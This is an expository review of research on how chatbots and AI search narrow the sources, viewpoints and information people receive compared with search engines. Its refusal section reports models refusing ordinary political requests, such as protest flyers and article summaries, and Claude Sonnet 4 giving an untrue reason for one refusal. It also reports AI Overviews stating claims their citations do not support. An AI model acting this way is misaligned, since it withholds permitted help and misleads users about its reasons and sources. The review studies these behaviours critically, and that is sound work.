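In *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 234,839 ChatGPT conversations held between 2023 and 2025. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection made by giving people free access to the chatbot and recording what they typed. The researchers trained a program to pick out the requests that a search engine could plausibly have answered.

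Only 21% of the requests were searchable, and the share fell over time. The rest included requests to write fiction, edit text, create images and play a role. The program counted a request as searchable only if its confidence was at least 90%, so some borderline requests were counted as not searchable. Even so, much of what people do with ChatGPT could not be replacing a list of links.

For a sample of the searchable requests, Yu and colleagues compared ChatGPT's replies with Google's top ten results. They used an embedding, which represents each text as a point in space, with similar texts close together. They scored each group of texts by the distance from its average position to its most distant text, so a higher score means the texts are more spread out.

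| Requests | Google results | ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| All searchable requests, using Google's top five results | 1.052 | 1.027 |
| Creative topics | 1.114 | 1.190 |

Google's results were more varied overall than the chatbots' answers, and the pattern was similar whether the comparison used the top one, three or ten results. Google's results were also more varied on most topics. Creative topics were the notable exception, perhaps because a chatbot can write something new for each request, while a search engine can only return pages that already exist.

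The difference between 1.052 and 1.027 is about 2.4%, and it is hard to know what that would mean to a reader. The score measures the spread across many people's questions, so it can't be used to tell whether any one answer left out a competing view. The score also depends on the single most unusual text in each group. To check whether this affected the result, Yu and colleagues used the 95th percentile instead and reported a similar result for the answers.

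Their finding about the questions is less secure. They conclude that ChatGPT lets people explore a wider range of subjects, because the most unusual non-searchable request was farther from the average than the most unusual searchable one (1.083 against 1.042). But the paper reports the same distance for both groups at the 95th percentile, 1.0329, so the difference may come from a few very unusual requests.

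Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of disagreement. Yu and colleagues used the same program that gave Wright's two contradictory sentences about Shannon a similarity of 0.94. On their scale, those sentences are only 0.35 apart, while "Claude Shannon is the father of quantum theory" is 0.62 from the true version, so a change of subject counts for more than a contradiction. A chatbot could give everyone the same side of a dispute and still score well by adding unrelated details.

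Wright and colleagues also scored their own answers with embeddings. By this measure, search was still more varied than the models, but most of the improvement over time disappeared, as did the effects of retrieval and model size.

### Do varied answers lead to more varied questions?

Yu and colleagues also found that the variety of people's questions fell by 4.6% between the start of a conversation and the 70th turn. When the researchers read a sample of the conversations, they saw that people tended to follow up on what ChatGPT had just told them.

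More varied answers from ChatGPT were followed by slightly more varied questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of a reply was associated with a 0.50% increase in the variety of the next question, after controlling for how unusual the current question was. Yu and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which narrow answers lead to narrow questions.

The effect is very small, and the data can't establish that the answers caused it. For example, someone planning an unusual project will ask unusual questions throughout and get unusual answers. Narrower questions aren't necessarily a loss either. Someone who starts with "is nuclear power safe?" and ends by asking how engineers test the welds on waste containers has probably learned a good deal.

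### One answer against one page of results

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, made a comparison much closer to an ordinary search. They assembled 4,706 queries on politics, science, shopping and everyday matters. In September 2025, they took the queries for which Google produced an AI Overview and compared Google's top ten results with the output of five AI search systems, including AI Overviews. For the ranked results, they counted only the titles, addresses and snippets because they assumed people often don't click.

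A language model listed the concepts, or themes, in all the outputs for a query, then checked which ones each system mentioned. Google's ten search results covered 78% of the concepts on average. The AI systems covered 71% to 78%, with Google's Gemini matching the search results. The first five search results usually reached high coverage, so the other five added little.

Each AI system shared 60% to 68% of concepts with the ranked results. They differed even more in the pages they used. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that among Google's ranked results, AI Overviews and Gemini, any two had only 11% to 18% of their combined sources in common.

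Ranked results did better when a query was unclear. On the 10% of queries where the systems agreed least, ranked results covered 67% of the concepts, compared with 55% for AI Overviews and 48% for a version of GPT-4o that could search but did not have to. Those queries included fragments such as "when did Queen Elizabeth". When asked "who is john malone at cc", two of the AI systems described a professor and the others described a billionaire of the same name. A list of links can include both men, so the reader can pick the right one.

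A concept is broader than a claim, so two answers can both include "reactor accidents" and reach opposite conclusions about them. Equal coverage of concepts therefore doesn't prove that readers see equal disagreement, so the researchers ran another test with 209 yes-or-no questions, chosen because they were hard for a language model to decide. They labelled each answer as yes, no or mixed. All ten of Google's results had the same label for only 16% of the questions, whereas an AI system gives one overall verdict.

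That figure probably exaggerates how often search reveals a real dispute. The researchers also used the "mixed" label for text that took no position, so nine "yes" snippets and one that didn't address the question would count as a lack of agreement. The AI systems gave a mixed verdict in 26% of cases.

Their verdicts were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the same questions five minutes later, between 9% and 27% of the verdicts changed, depending on the system. An AI Overview first denied that the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre and then confirmed it. Two people who asked five minutes apart would have read different claims, so pooling the answers would make the system look more diverse, but at least one person would have been misinformed.

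### What readers gain by opening the pages

Snippets show only part of what search offers, so for 60 of the queries Kirsten and colleagues collected the full text of the pages, an average of 7.4 per query. The full pages covered 95% of all the concepts, while the AI answers covered between 50% and 67%. The AI figures are lower than before partly because the full pages added new concepts to the list.

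About 21% of the concepts appeared only in the full pages, and many of these had little to do with the query. For a question about when Tetris was created, they included the Cold War and the future of gaming. Someone who only wants the date doesn't need these, though they might help someone writing a history of the game.

The pages also took much longer to read. They averaged 26,983 characters, about 12 times the length of a typical answer from Gemini, the chatbot with the longest answers. A reader with only two minutes would therefore probably find more relevant ideas in the answer than in the opening paragraphs of one page, though the pages would offer more to someone with an hour.

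### Counting only correct answers

Two of the same researchers later addressed the problem of errors in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026). The study asked ten models to name or write about a well-known person in one of six professions, with prompts such as "Write a short article about a well-known physicist". It counted a name only if it appeared on Wikipedia's list for that profession or a language model confirmed that the person was well known in it. This excluded, for example, Aristotle, whom one model had named as a woman philosopher.

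In ten attempts at the same prompt, the models averaged between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. All 100 of Llama 4's articles about a physicist were about Stephen Hawking. Together, the models named 70 of the 1,077 physicists on Wikipedia's list, or 6%. Coverage of the other professions ranged from 2% for composers to 24% for women philosophers.

Those percentages sound worse than they are, because nobody searching for a famous physicist would read 1,077 names either. The study had no search baseline, and many people would find Einstein at the top of Google's results too. The number of different names per ten attempts is more informative, and it points the opposite way from Wright's trend over time. In four of the five model families, the newer model named fewer people:

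| Family | Older model | Names | Newer model | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2.50 | GPT-5.2 | 2.17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.53 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.89 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | 3.53 | Llama 4 Scout | 1.97 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 | 3.97 | Qwen 3 | 2.78 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | 2.92 | Ministral 3 | 3.22 |

Only the drops for Google and Meta are clearly larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, and some of the paired models differ in size as well as age. Both trends could still be real, because Wright and colleagues counted every statement in long answers, while this test counted only which person the model chose. A newer model might choose Einstein more often and also include many more facts in each article about him.

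The same pattern appeared with mathematical proofs. There are at least 200 known proofs that infinitely many primes exist, but when the researchers asked models for one ten times, they kept getting Euclid's. That is fine for someone who just needs a proof, but less helpful to a student who didn't understand Euclid's version and would have followed another. The researchers accept that a standard answer is often the right one, and are more concerned about people who are exploring a subject or want alternatives.

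Those people can get more names by asking for alternatives. Ten separate attempts produced 2.9 valid names on average, but a single conversation in which the user kept asking "Can you suggest a different person?" produced 8.2. Raising the temperature made little difference. For example, Gemini 3 still named the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, though it introduced him in livelier prose.

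## Which sources do AI answers use, and what gets lost in the summary?

When a chatbot or search page uses retrieval, a search tool selects some web pages and the model condenses them into a few sentences or paragraphs. Information can be lost at either step. For example, the search tool may not select a campaign group's report on reactor safety, or the model may cite the report but use almost nothing from it.

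### Fewer sources in each answer, more sources overall

In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI search engines: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode. Most queries came from topics trending in the United States in the summer of 2025, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

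The AI engines cited 4.3 web pages per answer on average, compared with 10.3 on a page of search results. Grok cited no pages in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. But when Zhang and colleagues pooled all the results, 37% of the websites appeared only in the AI engines' answers. Another 38% appeared in both kinds of search, and the remaining quarter only in Google or Bing.

These findings are compatible because one counts the sources each reader sees, and the other counts the sources all readers see between them. Suppose 100 people each ask a different question. A search engine shows each person ten websites, eight of which are popular sites that everyone sees. An AI engine shows each person four websites, only one of which is a popular site that everyone sees.

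| | Search engine | AI engine |
|---|---|---|
| Websites each person sees | 10 | 4 |
| Popular sites that everyone sees | 8 | 1 |
| Sites that only one person sees | 2 × 100 = 200 | 3 × 100 = 300 |
| Different websites overall | 208 | 301 |

The AI engine uses 45% more websites in total, yet each person has six fewer to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues found weak evidence that AI engines spread their sources more evenly across websites than Google and Bing do. They used the Gini index, which is 0 when every website appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few websites account for nearly all appearances. All six AI engines had a lower index than Google and Bing, but the difference from both was statistically significant only for Gemini and Grok, the two that most often cited nothing. ChatGPT differed significantly from Google but not from Bing.

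Pooling also inflates the 37%, since six AI engines have more chances than two search engines to turn up an unusual website. Copilot alone supplied nearly half of the AI engines' citations, and few people consult all six. Pooling more than doubled the number of pages in *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), where four AI search tools together cited an average of 43.4 different pages per prompt across ten prompts, while the tool with the longest list cited 18.8.

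Answers that change from one run to the next raise the pooled total of sources, as they do with claims. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same queries twice under the same conditions, 78% of the combined sources from ordinary search appeared in both runs, compared with 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini.

AI summaries can also cite many references but rely heavily on one publisher. In summaries from Baidu, a Chinese search engine, a single website supplied 27.1% of all references, according to *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026). The most cited website in Google's Chinese-language summaries supplied 6.6%.

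### Which publishers gain and lose

Google's AI Overviews cite more pages than most chatbots do. Grossman and colleagues found an average of 9.24 sources per Overview in December 2025, slightly more than the 8.75 ranked results. But Google displayed only three automatically, and readers had to click to see the rest.

Popular websites were less prominent in the AI source lists than in the ranked results. A site among the 1,000 most popular came first in the ranked results for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% of the Overviews' source lists and 32.6% of Gemini's.

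Publishers' decisions explain part of this. Publishers can tell Google not to use their pages in Gemini's answers, and Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that had done so, including the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and *The New York Times*. This doesn't stop Google from using their pages in AI Overviews, but Overviews also cited these publishers less often than ordinary search did.

AI engines may also favour pages that are easier to read. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, pages from AI engines had an average reading level of 14.6 years of schooling, compared with 18.2 for pages from search engines. Such a preference could make AI engines less likely to use technical papers.

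Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews spread attention more widely than ranked results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 Overviews in March and April 2026. The five most common websites supplied 20% of the Overviews' citations, but 47% of the links elsewhere on the same results pages. By contrast, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 searches in 2024 and 2025 for *The Rise of AI Search* and found that AI answers linked more often than ranked results to the 1,000 busiest websites and less often to obscure ones.

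The choice of baseline may explain some of the difference. Xu and colleagues counted about 32 links per results page, and half of them led to YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms. Including those links makes the results page look dominated by a few sites. The two teams also used different searches, and Google changed its product between the two studies.

The baseline also matters for credibility, because an Overview's sources are on average more credible than a random link on the page but slightly less credible than the top link. Xu and colleagues scored news sites from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines expert and public ratings. The Overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the page. The top link averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the Overviews on the same searches.

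Answers to health questions show a similar loss. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The Overviews cited only 44% of the top five search results. They cited commercial publishers such as WebMD more often, and universities and government bodies less often. The pages they cited also did worse than the top five results on four of six standard credibility criteria.

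Zhang and colleagues also found no overall gain in credibility or political balance. Four of the six AI engines scored between Google and Bing for credibility, and Gemini scored lowest. Sources leaned left on average in all eight systems. The ranking of the engines is not very reliable, because these ratings covered at most 29% of the websites each engine returned and much of Bing's high credibility score came from links to its own site.

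### Whose news reaches Latin American readers

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) recorded where news outlets were based as well as how many appeared, because some outlets add more information than others. An unfamiliar website may add little if it repeats an international news agency, while a local newspaper may have the only account by a reporter who was there.

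The researchers chose 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine countries and used a language model to write a question about each. They then sent the questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models with web search. They asked in English and in the local language, and set the location to either the United States or the country concerned, to imitate different readers. This produced 49,207 requests.

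Kerche and colleagues calculated an effective number of outlets, using a different formula from the one for claims. It is based on how often two randomly chosen answers give the same outlet when one outlet is picked from each. If the two picks match one time in 25, the effective number is 25. The table gives the results for questions about events in the same country.

| System | Local reader, asking in the local language | Reader in the United States, asking in English |
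|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 |

Readers in the United States who asked in English got a narrower range of news from every language model than from any search engine. For local readers, two of the models used a narrower range of outlets than all three search engines, but Claude and Grok used a wider range than Google, the most widely used search engine.

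Local readers also got less domestic news from the models. Domestic outlets made up 41.3% of the news sources that search engines returned to them. The share was 3.6 percentage points lower with GPT-4o mini and 11.6 points lower with Perplexity, and the other two models fell in between. Google returned less domestic news than Bing or Yahoo, and GPT-4o mini's shortfall was not statistically significant compared with Google alone. The direction varied for other kinds of reader. GPT-4o mini gave people who asked in English from within the country 5.9 points more domestic news than the average search engine did.

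All four models are now old, and two were small, cheap versions, so current products may do better. Kerche and colleagues also counted only the pages that GPT-4o mini cited, but every page that the other three models retrieved. People using those three may therefore have seen fewer outlets than the table suggests.

### How much of each source reaches the summary

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied both which sources AI answers use and what the summaries leave out. They collected Google's ranked results and AI Overviews for 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. They also gave the queries to GPT-4o mini, once with web search and once without.

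GPT with search cited a median of three sources, while Google listed nine or ten results. Google's results included Wikipedia for 81% of queries, and GPT cited it for 49%. But because GPT cited so few pages, encyclopaedias and other reference works made up 27.3% of its citations, compared with about 10% of Google's results. Social media made up 13.4% of Google's results, 8.5% of the Overviews' citations and 0.1% of GPT's.

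For the second filter, Huang and colleagues used 1,100 queries per system and split the summaries into single facts. A program compared each fact with passages of about 100 words from every cited page and estimated the probability that each passage implied the fact. To score a page, they took the probability for its best-matching passage for each fact and averaged these over all the facts.

In AI Overviews, Wikipedia scored 5.4 percentage points above the average for pages cited in the same answer, while social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below it. An Overview may therefore cite a Reddit thread but use very little of what people wrote there. Pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below average in Overviews, which could matter for accounts of accidents or side effects.

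The method favours long pages, because a page with more passages has more chances to match a fact. Among cited pages of fewer than 200 words, the shortfall in AI Overviews was 21.7 points in one sample. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all the passages on each page instead of taking the best one, the shortfall shrank to 1.1 points. Wikipedia articles tend to be long and forum posts short, so length may explain part of those gaps too. The scores don't measure whether a page deserved more space. Ignoring a forum post is harmless if a better source contains the same fact, but not if the post describes an experience that no other source mentions.

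### Three articles in one sentence

A summary can lose information when its sources disagree. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to live near Northbank, a fictional nuclear power station. The search tool finds three articles, and the model writes: "Living near Northbank is safe, as radiation levels are well below the legal limit." Links to all three follow the sentence.

| Article | Kept | Dropped |
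|---|---|---|
| Government regulator | Radiation near the plant is well below the legal limit. | The operator took the measurements, most recently in 2023. |
| University study | Nothing | Childhood leukaemia was slightly more common within five kilometres, but there were few cases and the researchers could not identify a cause. |
| Residents' group | Nothing | The operator took three months to report a leak, so residents want independent measurements. |

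The summary omits the study's finding and its uncertainty, as well as the reason residents distrust the figures. None of the articles contains the summary's judgement that living there is "safe", which the model inferred from the radiation measurements.

A fairer version might read: "Measured radiation near Northbank is well below the legal limit, but the measurements come from the operator, which was slow to report a leak, and one study found slightly more childhood leukaemia nearby without identifying a cause." This is 23 words longer. A short answer can mention a disagreement, though not all the evidence behind it.

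Grossman and colleagues tested real AI Overviews and Gemini on debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. A third of the Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of those Overviews may have presented the other side further down.

A summary can also follow the least reliable source. Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua that was not due to start until later that night. The Overview named Paul as the winner. Only one of the several sources it cited, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, had Paul winning. Someone reading the list of links would have been more likely to notice that the other sources didn't agree.

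### Do AI answers leave out the doubt?

Words such as "perhaps" and "may" help readers judge how far to trust a statement. Huang and colleagues counted these tentative words, along with words that express certainty, such as "always" and "never".

| | GPT without search | GPT with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words, as a share of all words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certainty words, as a share of all words | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
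| Average length of an answer | 87 words | 140 words | 83 words |

Tentative words were 40% less common in GPT's answers with search than without it, and 60% less common in AI Overviews. Certainty words were also less common, by 30% and 50% respectively, so the figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that confident language was preserved. Because tentative words fell more, the ratio of certainty words to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

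Multiplying the share of tentative words by the average answer length gives about two tentative words per answer for GPT, with or without search, but only about one for Overviews. GPT's share was lower with search mostly because its answers were longer.

Huang and colleagues argue that the summaries sound more certain than their sources warrant. That may be true, but they compared the summaries with answers from a model without web access, not with the hedging on the cited pages. Dropping "probably" is reasonable when a model has just looked up a date. The Overviews also come from a different company's model, so the 60% figure mixes the effect of search with differences in how the two models write. A better test would check whether each hedged claim on a cited page is still hedged in the summary.

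### What citations can and cannot restore

In the Northbank example, a reader who opened all three links would recover everything in the "Dropped" column and also learn who had made each claim and when. But people rarely open the links, and even a reader who opened them all would miss a fourth article that the search tool never picked.

Citations are also less useful when the cited pages don't contain the claim. Xu and colleagues split their Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model check each one against all the pages that the Overview cited:

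- 89.0% had support, though sometimes only in vaguer terms.
- 7.0% did not appear on any cited page that the program could read.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page.
- 1.4% concerned a point on which the cited pages disagreed. One Overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, for example, when one source gave 2024 and another gave 2023.

The 11.0% without proper support is probably too high, because the program couldn't read posts and videos on social media. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also failed the check only because the cited page had changed by the time the program read it.

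Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for health questions. After correcting for errors by their checking program, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

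Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the health claims they checked, so the topic alone doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. But Agnoli and colleagues used detailed questions averaging 44 words, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches, most of which had three words or fewer. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page that the Overview cited. This is an easier test than checking each claim against its own citation, because a claim can pass even when the link beside it leads to a page that doesn't support it.

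Overviews most often lacked citations on questions where a mistake could do the most harm. Agnoli and colleagues classed some questions as high-risk, such as those about possible emergencies, and 17.6% of Overviews on these had no citations, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions.

An accurate citation doesn't make a claim true or a summary fair. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the Overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found no relationship between how accurate an Overview was and how well its citations supported it. In the Northbank example, the clause about radiation would pass a citation check because the regulator's article supports it, but the check would not show that the summary left out the other two articles.

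The pages that AI answers link to may also be AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through an AI detector. The detector labelled about 16% of the 19,154 pages it could classify as AI-generated, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share could be higher or lower. A reader who follows one of these links to check a summary may find another summary with its own omissions.

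## Do refusals and apologies make the narrowing worse?

When a chatbot refuses to answer, the reader learns nothing about the subject, whereas an incomplete summary still provides some information. But after a refusal, the reader at least knows that something is missing. Some chatbots refuse far more often than usual when asked about certain governments or in certain languages. For ordinary questions, incomplete answers may be the bigger problem. In a large test of voting questions in June 2026, they were much more common than refusals and would have been harder for voters to notice.

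### Where refusals come from

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) divides refusals into three kinds, each with a different likely source.

| Kind | Likely source | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A separate filter blocks the question or the answer. | An error message instead of a reply |
| Canned | A filter replaces the answer with a fixed text. | The same sentences, whatever the question was |
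| Generated | The model learned to refuse during training. | A newly written reply, often with a reason or an offer of other help |

The filters are usually smaller programs that check the model's input and output. The model learns to write refusals through supervised fine-tuning, where some example answers are refusals, and through preference training, which rewards it for declining harmful requests. Because the model picks its words partly at random, it may refuse a question one time and answer it the next.

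Refusals also happen for different reasons. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) uses a classification that separates "should not" from "cannot". For example, a chatbot "should not" help someone stalk a neighbour, and it "cannot" describe an event that happened after its training ended. Users can easily confuse the two, because "I can't help with that" could mean either.

### The case against refusals

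El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report about the use of AI in the Gaza war, including Lavender, an Israeli military system. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content". It didn't identify who had blocked the material, and gave a fuller reason only after more questions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material without any warning.

This case illustrates three complaints about refusals. Copilot's reply didn't direct the reader to another source. It presented what was probably a company's decision as a fact about the content. A reader who knew nothing about Lavender would not have learned from it that the subject is disputed. A list of links on the same subject would at least have shown some headlines and their publishers.

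El Touny suspects that companies refuse in order to avoid lawsuits. American law protects search engines and social networks from most claims over what other people publish, but courts have not settled whether it protects a company whose model writes the text itself. The motive is plausible, but El Touny has no evidence of Microsoft's actual reasons. El Touny would have preferred a warning about graphic material, an age check or a plain explanation of why the topic was sensitive.

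The case also weakens the complaint, because El Touny noticed the refusal, tried three other chatbots and got the summaries. El Touny would have had much less reason to keep looking after a misleading answer.

### Which politicians chatbots would not discuss

Noels and colleagues measured refusals on a much larger scale. They used responses from 14 models from 2024 to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. The requests, written in the six official languages of the United Nations, covered 2,371 people and produced 156,486 responses. Another language model compared each response with the person's Wikipedia entry.

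Only 3.3% of the responses, roughly 5,200, were refusals. Descriptions that didn't match the right person were more than twice as common, at 8.8%.

Refusals varied by model and by the country of the person asked about. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often about people born in Russia, and refused very often when asked in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Among Western models, a version of Gemini with its default safety filters on refused the most, particularly about people from the United States and other rich countries.

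Some of the replies labeled refusals weren't really refusals. One from Gemini explained that there were two famous men named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. Asked about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT said that many websites had information and linked to a search page, which didn't answer the question but did point the reader to other sources. In other cases a model said it didn't know the person, which is better than inventing a biography.

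### Testing for silent omission

Noels and colleagues also looked for silent omissions, where a model answers but leaves out relevant information without mentioning the gap. These omissions are harder to measure than refusals because someone has to decide what the answer should have contained.

The researchers had a language model check each description for praise and accusations under three headings: international crimes, human rights and the United Nations' development goals. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description of a person mentioned a particular point, the researchers counted an omission for every model that didn't. For example, the models broadly agreed in accusing 310 people from one group of developed countries of at least one crime. GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9% of them.

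Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out points that other models included. This suggests that a model with a low refusal rate can still omit information. The evidence is thin, however, because the models agreed on an accusation for only nine of the 57 people born in China, so one omission moves a model's score by 11 percentage points. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most models, and the test didn't adjust for length.

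A more basic weakness is that the test treats agreement among models as the standard. Most of the models were Western, so a Russian or Chinese model could score badly for reflecting a different view of what matters. The test also can't detect an omission that all 14 models share, such as a massacre none of them mentions, which is the kind of narrowing critics fear most.

### When a search engine had the information

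A refusal narrows what people see only if they could have found the information elsewhere. Urman and Makhortykh (2025) provide the most direct evidence that this sometimes happens. In *The silence of the LLMs*, they asked chatbots about Russian, Ukrainian and American politics in three languages. Bard, as Google then called its chatbot, consistently refused to answer questions in Russian about Vladimir Putin, even when Google's own search engine led to the relevant information.

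According to data leaked from the Russian company Yandex, the Russian authorities had issued censorship guidelines, and Bard's behaviour broadly matched them. This doesn't show that Google was following those guidelines, because a cautious filter on political subjects could have had the same effect. When Urman and Makhortykh later tested Gemini, Bard's successor, it still restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

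The cause is clearer for Chinese models, though not certain. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require Chinese AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and regulators check how they reply to politically sensitive questions. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question in 100 separate conversations.

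| Model, asked in Chinese | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. Some of those answers avoided the point. In reply to a question about internet censorship, a model wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Other answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. In Noels and colleagues' data, DeepSeek declined to answer a question about Liu. The refusal is frustrating, but someone who reads the false biography may not realise there is more to find out.

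Pan and Xu tested explanations other than regulation. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was larger, which suggests that Chinese training text wasn't the main cause. The Chinese models don't seem to have refused simply because they were weaker, since the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused the least of the four. Pan and Xu still caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

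A search engine's links may not give readers in China the information a chatbot withholds. Pan and Xu describe Baidu, a leading Chinese search engine, as censored too, and they used it to check which topics the government allowed people to discuss.

### Protest flyers and invented rules

Models from outside China also treat governments differently. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from six companies. Its study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, compared five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers sent all requests in English from Australia.

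When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused an average of 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
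| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Some of the reasons models gave for refusing were untrue. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, it described a rule that applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked only about Turkey would have wrongly believed that the model treated all political figures alike. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not a reliable account of why it refused.

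The Board couldn't tell whether the pattern came from the training text, later training or deliberate restrictions. It had switched off the cloud services' optional safety filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. Chatbot apps add their own instructions and filters, so they may refuse more or less often.

Writing a flyer is also different from answering a question. A chatbot that won't write a flyer about the Thai king may still describe the criticisms people make of him. The study is therefore better evidence about help with political expression than about access to information.

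The researchers also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether people should support a government. Models refused 41% of these requests for both groups of places. But the Board counted a reply as a refusal if it set out arguments on both sides without choosing one. Such a reply is better for viewpoint diversity than the one-word answer that counted as compliance. A high refusal rate on opinion questions can therefore mean that a chatbot is presenting more views.

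When models did choose, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for permissive places. That may be sensible advice for someone in Riyadh, but the request came from Australia.

### Refusals that prevent harm

Critics of refusals rarely want chatbots to answer everything. The Oversight Board also asked models for arguments justifying violence against leaders and for poems endorsing it, and the models refused more than 90% of the time. Few people would count those refusals as a loss of useful variety. Refusing can also prevent mistakes. NewsGuard's audits found more falsehoods once chatbots declined fewer prompts, and this may be part of the reason.

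Developers have been looking for something between a full answer and a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Older training taught a model to answer or refuse based on the request, while the newer method bases rewards on the reply's safety and helpfulness. An unsafe reply loses reward in proportion to the harm it could do, and a safe one earns reward for helping directly or indirectly, for instance by suggesting a safer route to the same goal.

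A student might ask how plants reprocess spent nuclear fuel, but so might someone who wants plutonium. A model trained in the older way might refuse outright, while one trained in the newer way could explain the principle and why governments worry about it, but leave out the operating details. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and much more helpful. A later method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

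For most readers a partial answer is clearly better than none, but it can hide the fact that something was left out, which a refusal makes obvious. If the reply about reprocessing leaves out some technical steps without saying so, the reader may not realize that anything is missing. A falling refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that readers are getting fuller answers.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

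Questions about voting allow a better test of omission because election law determines what a complete answer contains. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They wrote full answers from official sources and then compared the models' answers with them, so they didn't have to rely on agreement among models, as Noels and colleagues did.

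The researchers asked questions about ten American states in English and Spanish and collected 2,400 answers. Three-quarters of the questions were ordinary ones, such as how to vote by mail.

| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

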